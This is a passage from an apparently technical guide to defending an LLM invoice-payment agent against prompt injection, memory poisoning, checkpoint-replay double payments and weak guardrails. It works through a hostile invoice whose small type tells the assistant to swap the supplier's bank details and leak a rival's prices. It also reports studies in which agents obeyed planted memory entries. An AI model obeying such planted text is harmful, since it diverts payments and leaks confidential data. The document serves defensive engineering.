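bill  = ask_quarantined_model("Find the order, amount and account", email)
order = look_up_order(bill.order_number)
schedule_payment(order, bill.amount, bill.account)
```

An instruction in the email cannot add a fifth line to the program, because the program is written before any model reads the email. The email can still put a fraudster's account into `bill.account`. But the interpreter labels that value as coming from an email, so a policy that accepts only accounts from the verified list denies the payment.

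The CaMeL paper acknowledges, in a passage Willison quotes, that users must specify and maintain these policies, and that people who face constant approval requests grow tired of reading them.

The policy also runs late. CaMeL finds the problem only at the fourth line, after it has paid for a model call and two tool calls. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check the whole plan before any tool runs. Their software converts the program into a finite set of states, one for each point it can reach, and a model checker (a program that searches every path through the states) looks for a violation. If it finds one, it returns the offending path, and the privileged model tries to repair the plan. One of their sample rules is

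$$\mathbf{AG}\,\big(\text{call\_send\_money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient\_tainted} \lor \text{amount\_tainted})\big)$$

**AG** means "in every state on every path", and a *tainted* value is one that depends on untrusted data. The rule would reject the four-line program. It would also reject a program that took the account from the verified list, because the amount still comes from the email. An invoice assistant needs a weaker rule that allows an amount from the email after the program compares it with the order.

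CaMeLoT can also require that something eventually happens, which CaMeL's own policies can't express naturally. The company could require every plan to pay each invoice or refer it to a clerk, to help prevent invoices from going overdue without anyone knowing. The check covers only the plan, so the clerk may still leave the referral unread. The check also assumes a loop could run any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans.

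*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The privileged model writes a single branching plan in advance, and a quarantined model interprets the screenshots.

### FIDES: letting the model look, at a price

CaMeL's planner never sees what the tools return, so it cannot make a new plan after a surprising result. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a more flexible design from Microsoft called FIDES. *Information-flow control* means labelling data and using the labels to decide where the data may go. A FIDES label has two parts. *Integrity* is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and *confidentiality* can be the set of people who may read the data. When the system combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter value of each part:

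$$(i_1, R_1) \sqcup (i_2, R_2) = (\max(i_1, i_2),\; R_1 \cap R_2), \qquad T < U$$

Suppose Harlow's email has the label (U, {Harlow, clerks}) and the company's order record has (T, {clerks}). A summary of both gets (U, {clerks}), so it is untrusted and Harlow may not receive it.

Two basic policies use these labels. The first lets an action with consequences run only if trusted data alone led to it. The second lets data leave the company only if every recipient is permitted to read it. Ordinary code checks both policies before the tool runs.

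In the simplest version of this scheme, reading the first email makes the whole context untrusted and blocks every later consequential action. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables and showing the planning model only their names. The model can pass a variable to a tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model extract information from it. It can also read the variable itself, but that makes the context untrusted.

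A quarantined model can also return a restricted answer, such as yes or no to "Does this email dispute an invoice?" The policy may let the planner act on such an answer because one bit is too small to carry an instruction. But the email's author can gain more influence with each answer, and after ten yes-or-no questions may have chosen among 1,024 combinations of answers.

Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework on May 20, 2026, as an experimental feature that so far works only in Python. Developers can mark a tool as refusing untrusted input and limit how sensitive the data it sends may be. Microsoft's release announcement, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), states that the software treats output from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public by default. The documentation gives the default as untrusted and public and describes this as failing closed, but that is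 true only of integrity. If a developer forgets to label an order database, its prices count as public, and the confidentiality check does not block them from being sent out.

### A hostile invoice, call by call

An email that appears to come from Harlow Paper contains an invoice for £4,800 on a real order, number 4471. Below the invoice, in small type, are instructions for the assistant to replace Harlow's bank details and reply with the prices of a rival, Dale Paper. Suppose the assistant has its original five tools, the payment server looks up the account itself, and the model reads the email directly and obeys everything in it.

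| The model's call | Context before the call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read inbox | Trusted | Allowed; the context becomes untrusted |
| Edit supplier record, with the new account | Untrusted | Blocked: the tool requires a trusted context |
| Look up order, for Dale Paper's prices | Untrusted | Allowed: a lookup changes nothing, but only clerks may read the result |
| Send email, with the prices, to the sender | Untrusted; clerks only | Blocked: the context is untrusted and the sender may not read the prices |
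| Schedule payment, for order 4471 | Untrusted; clerks only | Blocked: the tool requires a trusted context |

The model followed both malicious instructions, but the company lost nothing. However, the last row would be the same for a legitimate invoice, so this version of the assistant can never pay anyone without approval.

Now suppose FIDES hides the email in a variable. The small type never reaches the planning model, so it can't prompt the model to edit the record or look up Dale Paper. The planning model has a quarantined model extract the order number and the amount into two more variables, then passes them to "schedule payment". The context is still trusted because the decision to pay came from the clerk's request. The two arguments are untrusted, so the developer has to allow untrusted arguments for this tool. The payment server then makes its own checks and sends £4,800 to Harlow's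 verified account.

Allowing those two arguments to come from the email lets its sender choose any open order and any amount up to that order's value, but not the account. Costa and colleagues' design supports a separate rule for each argument. The two main settings in Microsoft's release apply to a whole tool, so a developer using it would probably have to let the payment tool accept untrusted input and rely on the server's checks.

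### AgentSys: a separate context for each result

Wen and colleagues measured that early injections succeed more often. They built AgentSys to keep raw tool results out of the main agent's context. Before each tool call, the main agent declares which fields it expects back, such as an order number and an amount. A temporary worker agent reads the raw result and fills in the fields. The main agent receives the completed fields, and the framework discards the worker's context.

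A worker may call more tools, each with its own worker. If a call could change something, a validator model first checks whether it fits the user's request. The validator receives the request and a list of earlier calls but no raw results, so hostile text has fewer ways to reach it. If the validator rejects the call, another model deletes from the result anything that resembles an instruction, and the worker tries again.

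Unlike CaMeL, AgentSys lets the main agent change its plan while working, but its boundary is weaker than the paper's term "schema-validated" suggests. The framework checks that a worker's answer is a well-formed JSON object but does not enforce the declared fields. A worker that follows instructions in a hostile invoice could therefore add a "note" field containing an instruction. Even with a strict check, a text field such as the supplier's name could contain one, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Because its safety depends on how several models respond to hostile text, AgentSys offers a measured attack success rate rather than a guarantee.

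### What the labels guarantee

A labelled invoice assistant can have an enforced property: no email can make it change a supplier record, or copy data into a message to someone who may not read it, whatever the models output. This depends on several assumptions, most of which come from a list by Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*:

- Ordinary code runs the checks, and every tool call and every read of outside text goes through them.
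- The label is in place before the text reaches a model.
- Outsiders cannot write to any source that the developer labelled trusted. A calendar that accepts invitations from strangers fails this test, and so would a supplier database that suppliers can edit online.
- An attacker can't observe refused calls, or the side effects of showing a reply to the user. EchoLeak depended on such a side effect, a web address that loaded automatically.
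- A new session clears everything the model retained from outside text. Labels also have to stay attached to anything the assistant saves in its notes.
- The clerk's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. A hostile tool description would reach the planner directly, and *SPA* (2026) describes a system called ACE that avoids this by planning before it sees any installed tool's description.
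- The policies are right.

The last assumption is easy to get wrong. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves that changes to untrusted data cannot influence any value that tests as trusted. In one of its examples, the policy requires an email's subject and body to be trusted but does not test the recipient's address, which comes from untrusted text. Whoever wrote that text can therefore choose who receives the email, even though the theorem holds. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, adds that flows that are each permitted can still do harm in combination.

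Dongol gives computer-checked proofs of what simpler defences can achieve. The proofs compare the real agent with a hypothetical *reference agent*, which follows the same plan under the same controls but never obeys outside text. An agent is *relatively secure* if an attacker who can use it to tell two possible secrets apart could also do so with the reference agent. One theorem concerns a *fence*, which withdraws tools during a run. The agent is relatively secure if, when it first reads untrusted text, the framework permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. The theorem assumes that each injection causes only one call and that secrets don't affect when the model obeys an injection.

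When a tool is removed also matters. If the assistant reads an email, looks up prices and only then loses its email tool, the model can send out the prices before the tool is gone. Removing the tool between the email and the lookup is still too late, because the model may already hold private data from earlier work. The tool would have to be removed before the assistant reads the email, but then the assistant can't answer its suppliers.

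These proofs leave two gaps for a company that pays invoices. They cover only leaks, so they don't rule out an injection that diverts a payment without revealing anything. The basic definition also ignores how much the attacker learns at once. Suppose the assistant tells any supplier whether a quote is within budget. For any two possible budgets, a quote above the lower one but within the higher one would reveal which is real. An injection that made the assistant send the exact budget would therefore count as relatively secure, even though each normal reply reveals only one bit. Dongol defines a stricter version for such cases.

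### What gets past the labels

A label records where a value came from but does not show whether it is true. If Harlow bills £4,800 for goods worth £4,000 and the order allows £4,800, the company can overpay even though every label is correct. A hostile email can also make the quarantined model return an empty summary or the wrong order number.

The assistant's actions can also leak information. Costa and colleagues guarantee *explicit secrecy*, which covers direct copying of data but not inferences from the agent's behaviour. If the assistant asks Harlow for a new quote only when Dale Paper is cheaper, Harlow can infer something about Dale's prices from the request, even though it contains none of them.

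People can also override the controls. In Microsoft's version, a developer can turn each blocked call into an approval request, and a tired clerk may agree to send the price list. An approval can also be too broad. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply, but the system records only that one message may go out. An injected instruction uses up this approval to send private data, and the system then blocks the real reply. Tying the approval to the exact message prevents this.

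### Tasks solved and attacks blocked

AgentDojo pairs 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging systems with planted attacks. Costa and colleagues tested their designs on it with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a plain agent. With the checks, no attacks succeeded against either the plain agent or FIDES, so the checks provided the security, while the hidden variables let the agent complete more tasks.

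The evaluation marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the test suite used it, so the fact that no attack succeeded confirms only that the software enforces its rules. A company using the software has to guess which data attackers will use and may guess wrong.

Averaged over the four settings, the checks lowered the plain agent's task completion rate from 84% to 42%, while FIDES completed 50% with checks. On banking tasks, the closest to invoice processing, the plain agent completed 99% without checks and 38% with them, and FIDES completed 53%. Many banking tasks failed by design because they asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. A stronger model helped in some settings. FIDES completed 41% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's o1.

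Wen and colleagues compared more defences with a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | Tasks solved, no attack | Tasks solved under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Spotlighting, which marks outside text as data | 59.9% | 45.4% | 35.2% |
| Tool filter, which removes tools the task does not need | 61.5% | 50.7% | 8.3% |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 33.4% | 0% |
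| AgentSys, separate contexts only | 56.1% | 52.6% | 2.2% |
| AgentSys, complete | 64.4% | 52.9% | 0.8% |

AgentSys has the best balance here, though its own developers ran the comparison. CaMeL probably scored low partly because the test used a small model, which has trouble writing a correct program in advance. Both defences use far more computation. The whole test took 0.82 million tokens (the units of text that models process) with no defence, 3.25 million with AgentSys and 6.09 million with CaMeL.

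Attacks on AgentSys succeeded more often when a second model kept rewriting the planted text after each failure. The overall success rate rose from 0.78% to 2.06%, and the rate in the banking tasks rose from 2.78% to 6.94%. Those rates are high enough that a company whose inbox is open to anyone has good reason not to give the model control of its bank account.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons make information-flow control look worse than it is. In these comparisons, a protected agent fails a task if the policy blocks one call, while the unprotected agent acts freely. In real products, though, people usually have to approve an unprotected agent's risky actions. Kolluri and colleagues therefore count the approvals each agent needs. On AgentDojo, basic labels cut that number by a factor of up to 1.5 with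 no loss of completed tasks.

Their own agent, Prudentia, adds to FIDES by telling the planning model about the labels and policies so that it can choose a plan that complies. It completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any approvals, and reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. It can also ask the user to *endorse* a piece of text, which changes its label to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. This saves time when the email is a colleague's to-do list, but a clerk who endorsed the hostile Harlow email would remove the integrity check from everything it asks for. The approval count also assumes that no attack is under way and that users approve every request, so it measures how often users are interrupted, not how well they spot a harmful request.

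### Training models to resist

Developers also train models to resist prompt injection, for example on cases in which the model follows the user's instructions and ignores those inside retrieved documents. Unlike labels, this training needs no policies, doesn't interrupt anyone, and allows tasks in which a document has to guide the agent, like the banking tasks that FIDES blocks. It can also help where labels can't, by making a model less likely to follow an email's instruction to misreport an amount. Current models often resist, as three Claude models did in the small trials with injected instructions and risky pairs of skills.

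Developers publish how often their models resisted attacks in tests in the system cards that accompany new models, but even a low rate of successful attacks can be too high. Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 differently worded emails and the company wants at most a 5% chance that any of them works. If the attempts are independent, each can have at most about a 0.005% chance of success. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, a tester would need nearly 60,000 attempts without one success, all representative of what real attackers will try.

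That last condition is the hardest to meet. Dongol cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers who adapted to their target got past twelve published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, including spotlighting. The figures for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are old by late 2026. Newer models probably resist the same planted texts better, but their resistance to an attacker who adapts to them would have to be measured separately.

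The invoice assistant can use both approaches. Labels and the payment server's rules should govern supplier records, outgoing email and payments, where even one successful attack is unacceptable. Training has to protect the values that the quarantined model extracts, including the amount of each payment. Microsoft recommends a cheaper model for that role, such as GPT-4o-mini, but the quarantined model reads the hostile text. The company should therefore test candidates with hostile invoices before choosing the cheapest.

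## Storing state and memory

The labels and payment rules apply while a run is under way, but a run may crash halfway through a payment or wait a week for the finance manager. The framework then has to continue from saved state, which may no longer match the bank's records. The assistant's supplier notes last even longer, so a false note can affect its work long after someone has deleted the email it came from.

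### What a checkpoint saves

LangGraph runs a graph in *super-steps*. In each one, it runs every node that is due and then saves a checkpoint, as LangChain's *Checkpointers* explains. The invoice graph has only one node due at a time, so LangGraph saves a checkpoint after each node.

Microsoft's framework follows the same schedule. Its checkpoints hold the state of each node, messages waiting for the next step, unanswered requests and shared data. Developers who write a custom node must add code that saves and restores its internal data. If a node keeps a running total of the day's payments but lacks that code, the total starts again from zero when a new copy of the workflow resumes the run, and a daily limit based on it no longer works.

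Checkpoints often leave out files as well. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, ran 347 tasks on each of five systems, restored a random checkpoint from each run and looked for mismatches. In 67.2% of the 1,735 runs, the checkpoint left out internal data that later steps needed, and the restored run had a different version of that data. This never happened with E2B, which saves a sandbox's files and memory together. Wu and colleagues counted any data that could change a task's outcome, so many of these cases are probably reliability problems rather than openings for an attacker.

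LangGraph lets developers choose when to save a run's state. The "exit" setting saves only when a run ends or pauses, "async" saves while the next step is already running, and "sync" finishes saving before the next step starts. An assistant that makes payments should use "sync", because otherwise a crash could erase the record of steps that came before the payment.

### One invoice, two payments

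A resumed LangGraph run restarts the interrupted node from the beginning, not from the line of code where it stopped. Suppose the payment node calls the bank directly, without the payment server's checks, and Harlow Paper's £4,800 invoice has just matched its order. The last two columns show the total the bank has paid, first without and then with an *idempotency key*, a label that lets the bank recognise a repeated request.

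| Time | Event | Latest checkpoint | Paid, no key | Paid, with key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00:00 | The comparison finds a match | "Matched, pay next" | £0 | £0 |
| 9:00:01 | The payment node sends its request, and the bank pays | "Matched, pay next" | £4,800 | £4,800 |
| 9:00:02 | The machine crashes before the node finishes | "Matched, pay next" | £4,800 | £4,800 |
| 9:05:00 | The run resumes, and the node sends its request again | "Matched, pay next" | £9,600 | £4,800 |
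| 9:05:01 | The node finishes | "Paid" | £9,600 | £4,800 |

An operation is *idempotent* if running it several times has the same effect as running it once. The key makes the payment idempotent because the bank stores the key with the first payment, finds the same key again at 9:05 and ignores the duplicate.

An attacker can cause such a crash on purpose, without a prompt injection. Wu and colleagues built a LangGraph workflow in which one node paid an invoice and then fetched the receipt from a server that the attacker controlled. The server waited for the payment and then returned an error, which made the node fail. When the run resumed, it paid the invoice again under the same approval.

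LangChain advises developers to put each operation that affects outside systems in a separate *task*, whose saved result a resumed run can reuse. For example, if a payment and its receipt are separate tasks and the receipt fails, the resumed run would not repeat the payment. It would still repeat the payment if the crash came after the bank paid but before the result was saved.

Saving "paid" before calling the bank only reverses the problem, because a crash between the two steps then leaves the invoice unpaid. Wu and colleagues tried both orders in 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and caused a failure between the two steps each time. Acting before saving went wrong in 90 workflows, and saving before acting in 93. Changing the order therefore doesn't solve the problem, although these figures don't measure how often real systems crash between the two steps.

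### Who creates the key

An idempotency key works only if the repeated request carries the same key. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, running the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, with a simulated bank that rejected duplicate reference numbers. The model wrote its own reference for each transfer. After a restore, it wrote a new one, so the bank paid again in all ten trials. The bank made no duplicate payments in ten trials without a restore. Ten trials is a small sample, but it seems clear that the duplicates occurred because the model had to generate the reference again.

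Ordinary code should therefore create the key. AWS's *Idempotency and retries* advises generating it in a separate step and saving it before the payment step begins. Temporal's *Activity Definition* suggests building it from the ID of the workflow run and the ID of the action. That key stays the same when the engine retries the payment, but changes when a clerk starts a new run for the same invoice. Continuum's *Idempotency*, the documentation of a small open-source library, describes a key that avoids this problem by naming the outside operation, such as the charge for a particular order.

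For the invoice assistant, the key could combine the supplier's ID with the invoice number, plus an instalment number if the company pays in parts. If a supplier resends an invoice under a new number, the invoice would get a new key, so the payment server still needs its limit on total payments for each order.

The amount should also come from saved state. If a model rereads the invoice after a crash and returns £4,300, the bank may ignore the request as a duplicate while the company's records show the wrong amount. The invoice graph avoids this because LangGraph has already saved the extraction node's result. A free loop may have the model write the whole tool call again. In 67.7% of runs in Wu and colleagues' tests with DeepSeek-v4, replay led to a different result that could affect the outcome.

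### What durable execution guarantees

*Durable execution* means saving the progress of a long process so that it can survive crashes. Temporal, a durable execution engine, calls each outside action an *activity*. After a crash, it reruns the workflow's code but takes the results of completed activities from a saved history.

Temporal guarantees that a retried activity will appear to the workflow to have completed exactly once, but the activity itself may run several times. For example, an activity might ask a bank to make a payment. If the machine running the activity crashes after the bank pays but before the machine reports the result, the workflow history contains no result, and Temporal runs the activity again. Temporal relies on the bank to detect the duplicate request.

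AWS lets developers choose what happens after an interruption:

- *At least once* is the default. The interrupted step runs again, which is safe for reading an order or for a payment with a key.
- *At most once* records that the step has started before running it. After an interruption, the engine reports an error instead of running the step again. The developer also has to switch off retries, because the limit applies separately to each attempt.

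If a machine crashes after recording the start of an at-most-once payment step but before calling the bank, and the step has no retries, the payment is never sent. AWS's description of such steps as running "exactly once" is therefore too strong. Temporal's *What is idempotency?* more accurately notes that "at most once" includes zero times. For a bank that doesn't accept idempotency keys, at-most-once is still the better setting, provided the error goes to a clerk who can check whether the payment went out.

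The payment server can also lose track of a payment. It refuses to pay an invoice if its database already lists a payment, but it may crash after the bank pays and before it updates the database. It should save the key and the status "payment started" before it calls the bank, so that it can repeat the request with the same key after a crash. The bank's limit of one payment per key is then an enforced property, as long as code creates the keys and the bank keeps them longer than any run can wait.

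Zheng and colleagues reviewed 12 agent frameworks and tools and found reports of repeated actions or related problems in all of them. None enforced exactly-once execution at the point where a tool acts. The researchers propose logging irreversible actions and, after a restore, using a second model to compare each new call with the log. The software would return the old result for a repeated call and block a changed one until an operator approved a new branch. They had not yet built this system, and a mistake by the second model could let a duplicate through. The design may still be useful for services that don't accept idempotency keys.

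### Checking permissions again

When a LangGraph run pauses for approval, it can wait indefinitely. The assistant might ask the finance manager on Monday to approve a payment to Harlow and get the approval a week later. If a clerk disputes the invoice, removes Harlow's account from the verified list or suspends the assistant in the meantime, the saved state doesn't change.

Wu and colleagues found no general mechanism in the systems they reviewed for rechecking such outside facts after a restore. They demonstrated the danger with Cline, a coding agent, in a task that moved settings between mailboxes. The user had authorised a forwarding rule for a test mailbox. A rollback restored that pending step, but by then the mail service was set to the real mailbox, so the agent forwarded real email. Their benchmark had found no mismatches with outside facts in Cline, so finding none on that benchmark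 is weak evidence of safety.

Restoring a checkpoint can also give an agent back an approval it has already used. In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, an agent used a single-use approval to delete a customer's data, then regained the approval when the agent was restored to an earlier checkpoint. A service that checked only the approval's signature accepted it again in both attempts, while one that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every reuse.

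The payment server should therefore check the current facts immediately before each payment:

- The assistant still has permission to make payments.
- The supplier's account is still on the verified list.
- No clerk has disputed the invoice.
- The manager's approval covers this invoice and amount, is recent enough and has not paid for anything else.

The server should link the approval to the idempotency key. Otherwise it might reject a legitimate retry because the approval looks used. With both on record, it can recognise the retry and request the original result from the bank.

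LangChain's *Interrupts* also warns that code before the pause runs twice, because the node starts again when the manager answers. If the node emails Harlow that payment is on its way and then asks for approval, Harlow gets two emails, and gets the first even if the manager refuses. The node should ask for approval before sending the email, or the email should go in a separate node after the approval.

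Anyone who can edit a checkpoint may be able to skip the approval. Microsoft tells developers to treat checkpoint storage as a trust boundary and never to load checkpoints from untrusted sources. LangGraph's function for editing saved state can attribute an edit to a particular node, including the approval node. Access to that function can therefore let someone approve payments, unless the payment server checks the manager's approval against its own records.

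### Undoing what a run has done

Restoring a checkpoint doesn't bring back money or emails. A *compensating action* is a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as a refund for a charge. It may leave some of the damage in place:

| What happened | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant scheduled a wrong payment for tomorrow | Cancel it | Nothing, if a clerk notices today |
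| Harlow received £4,800 twice | Request a refund or a credit against its next invoice | The company lacks the money until Harlow agrees |
| A fraudster received a payment | Ask the bank to recall it | The fraudster may already have moved the money |
| A supplier received a rival's prices | Ask it to delete the email | The supplier knows the prices |

A compensating action needs a record of what it has to offset. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that creates a new cloud credential and crashes before saving the credential's ID. The resumed run creates another, and the first stays active but untracked. The payment server should therefore keep payment references outside the checkpoint. Refund requests also need their own keys, or a crash could lead the assistant to ask Harlow for £4,800 twice.

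Developers can make more errors reversible by putting the irreversible step last and delaying it. If payments wait in a queue until the next morning, clerks have an afternoon to cancel them. An email can't be recalled once it is sent, which is a good reason to check its recipient and contents first.

### How memory affects later runs

All the assistant's runs share one store of supplier notes, and each run may add to it. When the next invoice arrives, the framework retrieves notes for that supplier, either by an exact key such as the supplier's ID or by searching for text with a similar meaning. Some systems summarise new material before saving it.

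Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, describe this cycle with two functions, one for retrieval and one for updates. Let $M$ be the memory and $x$ the new task. In slightly simplified form,

$$R = \mathrm{ret}(M, x), \qquad \tau = F(x, R), \qquad M' = \mathrm{upd}(M, \delta)$$

Here $R$ is the text the framework retrieves, $F$ is the agent, $\tau$ is the sequence of tool calls it makes, and $\delta$ is the new information it saves. The next task starts with $M'$.

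*Memory poisoning* means getting a false or hostile entry into $M$, such as the fraudster's claim that Harlow Paper has moved to a new account. A week later, the fraudster's email may be gone, and the entry looks like something the assistant established itself.

### From Storage to Steering

Xu and colleagues measured this effect by planting entries in memory that told an agent which tool to use or in what order to work. They selected 36 tools each from LangChain and LlamaIndex and gave each tool a safe and a risky version. They ran the tests with GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In most tests, they cleared the conversation before giving the agent a harmless task, so the instruction could reach the agent only through memory.

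Agents used the risky tool in 97.2% to 100% of trials, depending on the model and framework. They carried out steps in an unsafe order in 52.8% to 69.4% of trials. Neither happened when there was no planted entry or only a harmless one. The entries also worked on other kinds of task and after more than 30 rounds of interaction. When a user corrected an agent in conversation, the agent went back to the risky tool once a later task retrieved the entry again. For the invoice assistant, telling the model "That account is wrong" is therefore not enough, and the note has to be deleted.

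The standard system prompt in these tests told the models to put stored preferences ahead of default guidelines. Removing that sentence lowered the success rate only to 94.4% for two models and left the third at 100%. Adding 100 harmless entries had a similarly small effect.

A more important difference is that the planted entries arrived in ordinary conversation and resembled a user's preferences, which an assistant should normally follow. A supplier's email might be harder to turn into such an entry. Chu reports that another attack, MINJA, got its entries into memory 98.2% of the time using only ordinary queries, but that figure doesn't measure how often the entries caused harm. All three models in Xu and colleagues' study date from 2025, so newer models need their own tests.

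Xu and colleagues also tried a defence that kept developers' rules and users' preferences in separate stores. In the full version of this defence, the system prompt also stated that rules always take priority. The table shows how often agents still used the risky tool.

| Framework and model | One store | Separate stores | Separate stores and priority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, GPT-5 mini | 100% | 88.9% | 8.3% |
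| LangChain, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2% | 50.0% | 2.8% |
| LangChain, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 63.9% |
| LlamaIndex, GPT-5 mini | 97.2% | 94.4% | 5.6% |
| LlamaIndex, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 94.4% | 58.3% |
| LlamaIndex, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The same Claude model's rate went from 2.8% to 58.3% when only the framework and its tools changed, so a team that tested the defence in LangChain would have learned little about how it performs in LlamaIndex. Because the priority rule is only text in a prompt, even the low measured rates are not guarantees, and a company shouldn't rely on them to protect its bank account.

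### What summaries leave out

Summarising entries before saving them cut the share of trials in which the planted instruction got into memory to 61–64%, from 97–100% when the agent saved it directly. The instruction still worked every time it got in.

A summary that drops a hostile instruction could just as easily drop a legitimate one, though Xu and colleagues didn't test this. The risk grows with each round of summarising. If a clerk's instruction "don't pay Harlow Paper until I've checked" has a 95% chance of surviving each summary, it has about a 60% chance of surviving ten.

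Asking the model to preserve important instructions may help, but the company should keep restrictions on payments outside the conversation. A clerk could press a button that puts Harlow on hold in the supplier database, and the payment server would refuse to pay Harlow until a clerk removed the hold. Developers can also have the framework copy standing restrictions word for word into every new context, though the model may still ignore them.

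Summaries can omit reasons for doubt as well as instructions. For example, "An email from an unknown sender claims that Harlow has a new account" may become "Harlow has a new account", which leaves out the reason to distrust the claim. Ordinary code, rather than the model, should therefore attach the original sources and labels to each summary, because a model might leave them out.

### Notes in the wrong hands

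Memory can also pass information between people who shouldn't share it. Xu and colleagues cite MEXTRA, an attack that extracts private conversations from an agent's memory by questioning the agent. The invoice assistant could leak information even without an attacker. A search for notes on "Harlow" might return entries for both Harlow Paper and Harlow Packaging, and the model might mention one company's discount in an email to the other.

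A model told to keep suppliers apart will tend to do so, but the instruction doesn't guarantee it. Code should instead file each note under a supplier ID and retrieve only notes with the ID on the matched order. For a Harlow Paper order, a similarity search can still choose which notes to use, but only from Harlow Paper's.

Saved conversations need the same separation. In LangGraph, an application loads a conversation by its thread ID. Like an MCP handle, that ID should not count as proof of identity. Otherwise one clerk could open another's conversation and read, for example, a manager's comments on a supplier dispute.

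### A note about a changed bank account

Suppose an email arrives on March 4 saying that Harlow Paper has changed banks. The assistant wants to remember this for the next invoice. The developer has to decide how the store handles such a note:

| Choice | Rule | What happens to the Harlow note |
|---|---|---|
| Who may write | The assistant may record claims; only clerks may record account details or payment restrictions | The store accepts the claim but not the account number |
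| Source | Code attaches the email's ID, sender, date and untrusted label | The note appears as an unconfirmed claim |
| Expiry | A claim lasts 14 days unless a clerk confirms it | The framework stops retrieving it after March 18 |
| Separation | Code files notes by supplier ID | Only runs for Harlow Paper retrieve it |
| Review | A clerk checks any claim that could affect a payment | A clerk phones Harlow on a number the company already holds |
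| Deletion | Deleting a note also deletes summaries and notes based on it | If Harlow denies the change, the claim disappears everywhere in the store |

The entry itself might look like this:

```
supplier:    Harlow Paper (ID 2207)
claim:       has changed banks
source:      email 88131, received March 4, sender unconfirmed
label:       untrusted
expires:     March 18
clerk task:  phone Harlow by March 6
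```

If Harlow's next invoice arrives on March 5, the payment server uses the account on the verified list, however the note is worded. If Harlow really has closed its old account, the payment may bounce, so the clerk's task has a deadline.

The note could still mislead a clerk. If the assistant says that "Harlow has changed banks", the clerk might add the new account without phoning Harlow to check. The approval screen should show the source beside the claim, and adding an account to the verified list should require a record of the call. Neither measure can stop a clerk who invents a record or calls the number in the fraudster's email.

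Claims in memory can expire automatically. If the assistant rewrites the note on March 17, the new version should keep the original expiry date, or repeated rewrites could preserve a false claim indefinitely. A restriction such as "don't pay Harlow" should stay in force until a clerk lifts it. If it expired automatically, the payment would go ahead without anyone deciding that it should.

Deleting a note from the store doesn't remove it from old checkpoints, which contain the context of past runs. LangChain's *Persistence* warns that checkpoints accumulate and suggests deleting them periodically, mainly to save storage and time. Deleting them also helps with safety, because if someone resumes a run from March 5, the deleted claim about Harlow's account goes back into the model's context, and the assistant may write it into the store again. The framework should check a restored context against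 a list of deleted notes before the model receives it, and start a new run if it finds a match.

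## Adding guardrails and human approval

The payment server's rules and the labels on outside text can't stop the assistant from promising suppliers payment terms that nobody agreed to, or from paying a matching invoice for goods that never arrived. To catch such cases, developers add guardrails and ask people to approve some actions.

### Rules, schemas, classifiers and judges

The simplest guardrail is a fixed rule in code, which gives the same answer every time but tests only what its author thought of. A sample filter in LangChain's *Guardrails* rejects any request that contains "hack", "exploit" or "malware". It would reject "Pay Hackney Stationers" and accept "Get into the supplier's account without the password". A sample rule in LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* lets a database query run without approval if it starts with SELECT, the command for reading data. On a database that accepts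 several commands in one request, a query could start with SELECT and then delete every order.

Rules also block legitimate actions when the user gives permission in a form the rules don't cover. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports 22 test runs with false alarms. In 15 of them, the user had authorised the recipient in ordinary prose, but the rule checked only a list.

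A schema check tests whether a tool call has the right form. Consider two calls to the payment tool:

```
{"invoice": "HP-1093", "order": 4471, "amount": 4800.00}
{"invoice": "HP-1093", "order": 4417, "amount": 4800.00}
```

Both calls pass the type check, because each has a text field, a whole number and an amount. Only the first pays against the right order, but which order is right depends on facts outside the call. Corrections made by a person have the same problem. According to LangChain's *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware*, the framework's newer approval mode checks that a reviewer's edits have the right types, and for some tools it doesn't check them at all, so a manager who types £48,000 instead of £4,800 would get no warning.

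The other two kinds of guardrail use models. A trained classifier sorts text or actions into categories, such as "contains a planted instruction". A judge is a general language model that checks the proposed action against written criteria and returns a verdict. Either might catch the promise of unagreed payment terms, which no simple rule would, but both make errors, and developers can only find out how often by testing. The code around a judge can also be wrong. LangChain's sample instructs a judge to answer "SAFE" or "UNSAFE" and blocks the response only if the answer contains "UNSAFE". If the judge outputs "This is dangerous", a refusal or nothing at all, the response goes through. Accepting only the exact answer "SAFE" would fix this.

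### Which calls a check covers

A guardrail protects only the calls that go through it. The table summarises the current documentation of two frameworks.

| Check | What it covers | When it runs | After a handoff to another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI input guardrail | The user's initial input | Alongside the agent, unless the developer chooses blocking mode | Does not run for the new agent |
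| OpenAI output guardrail | The final output | After the agent produces it | Runs only for the agent that gives the final output |
| OpenAI tool guardrail | Function tools it is attached to; not hosted, computer, shell or patch tools | Before or after each call | Still runs, because it belongs to the tool |
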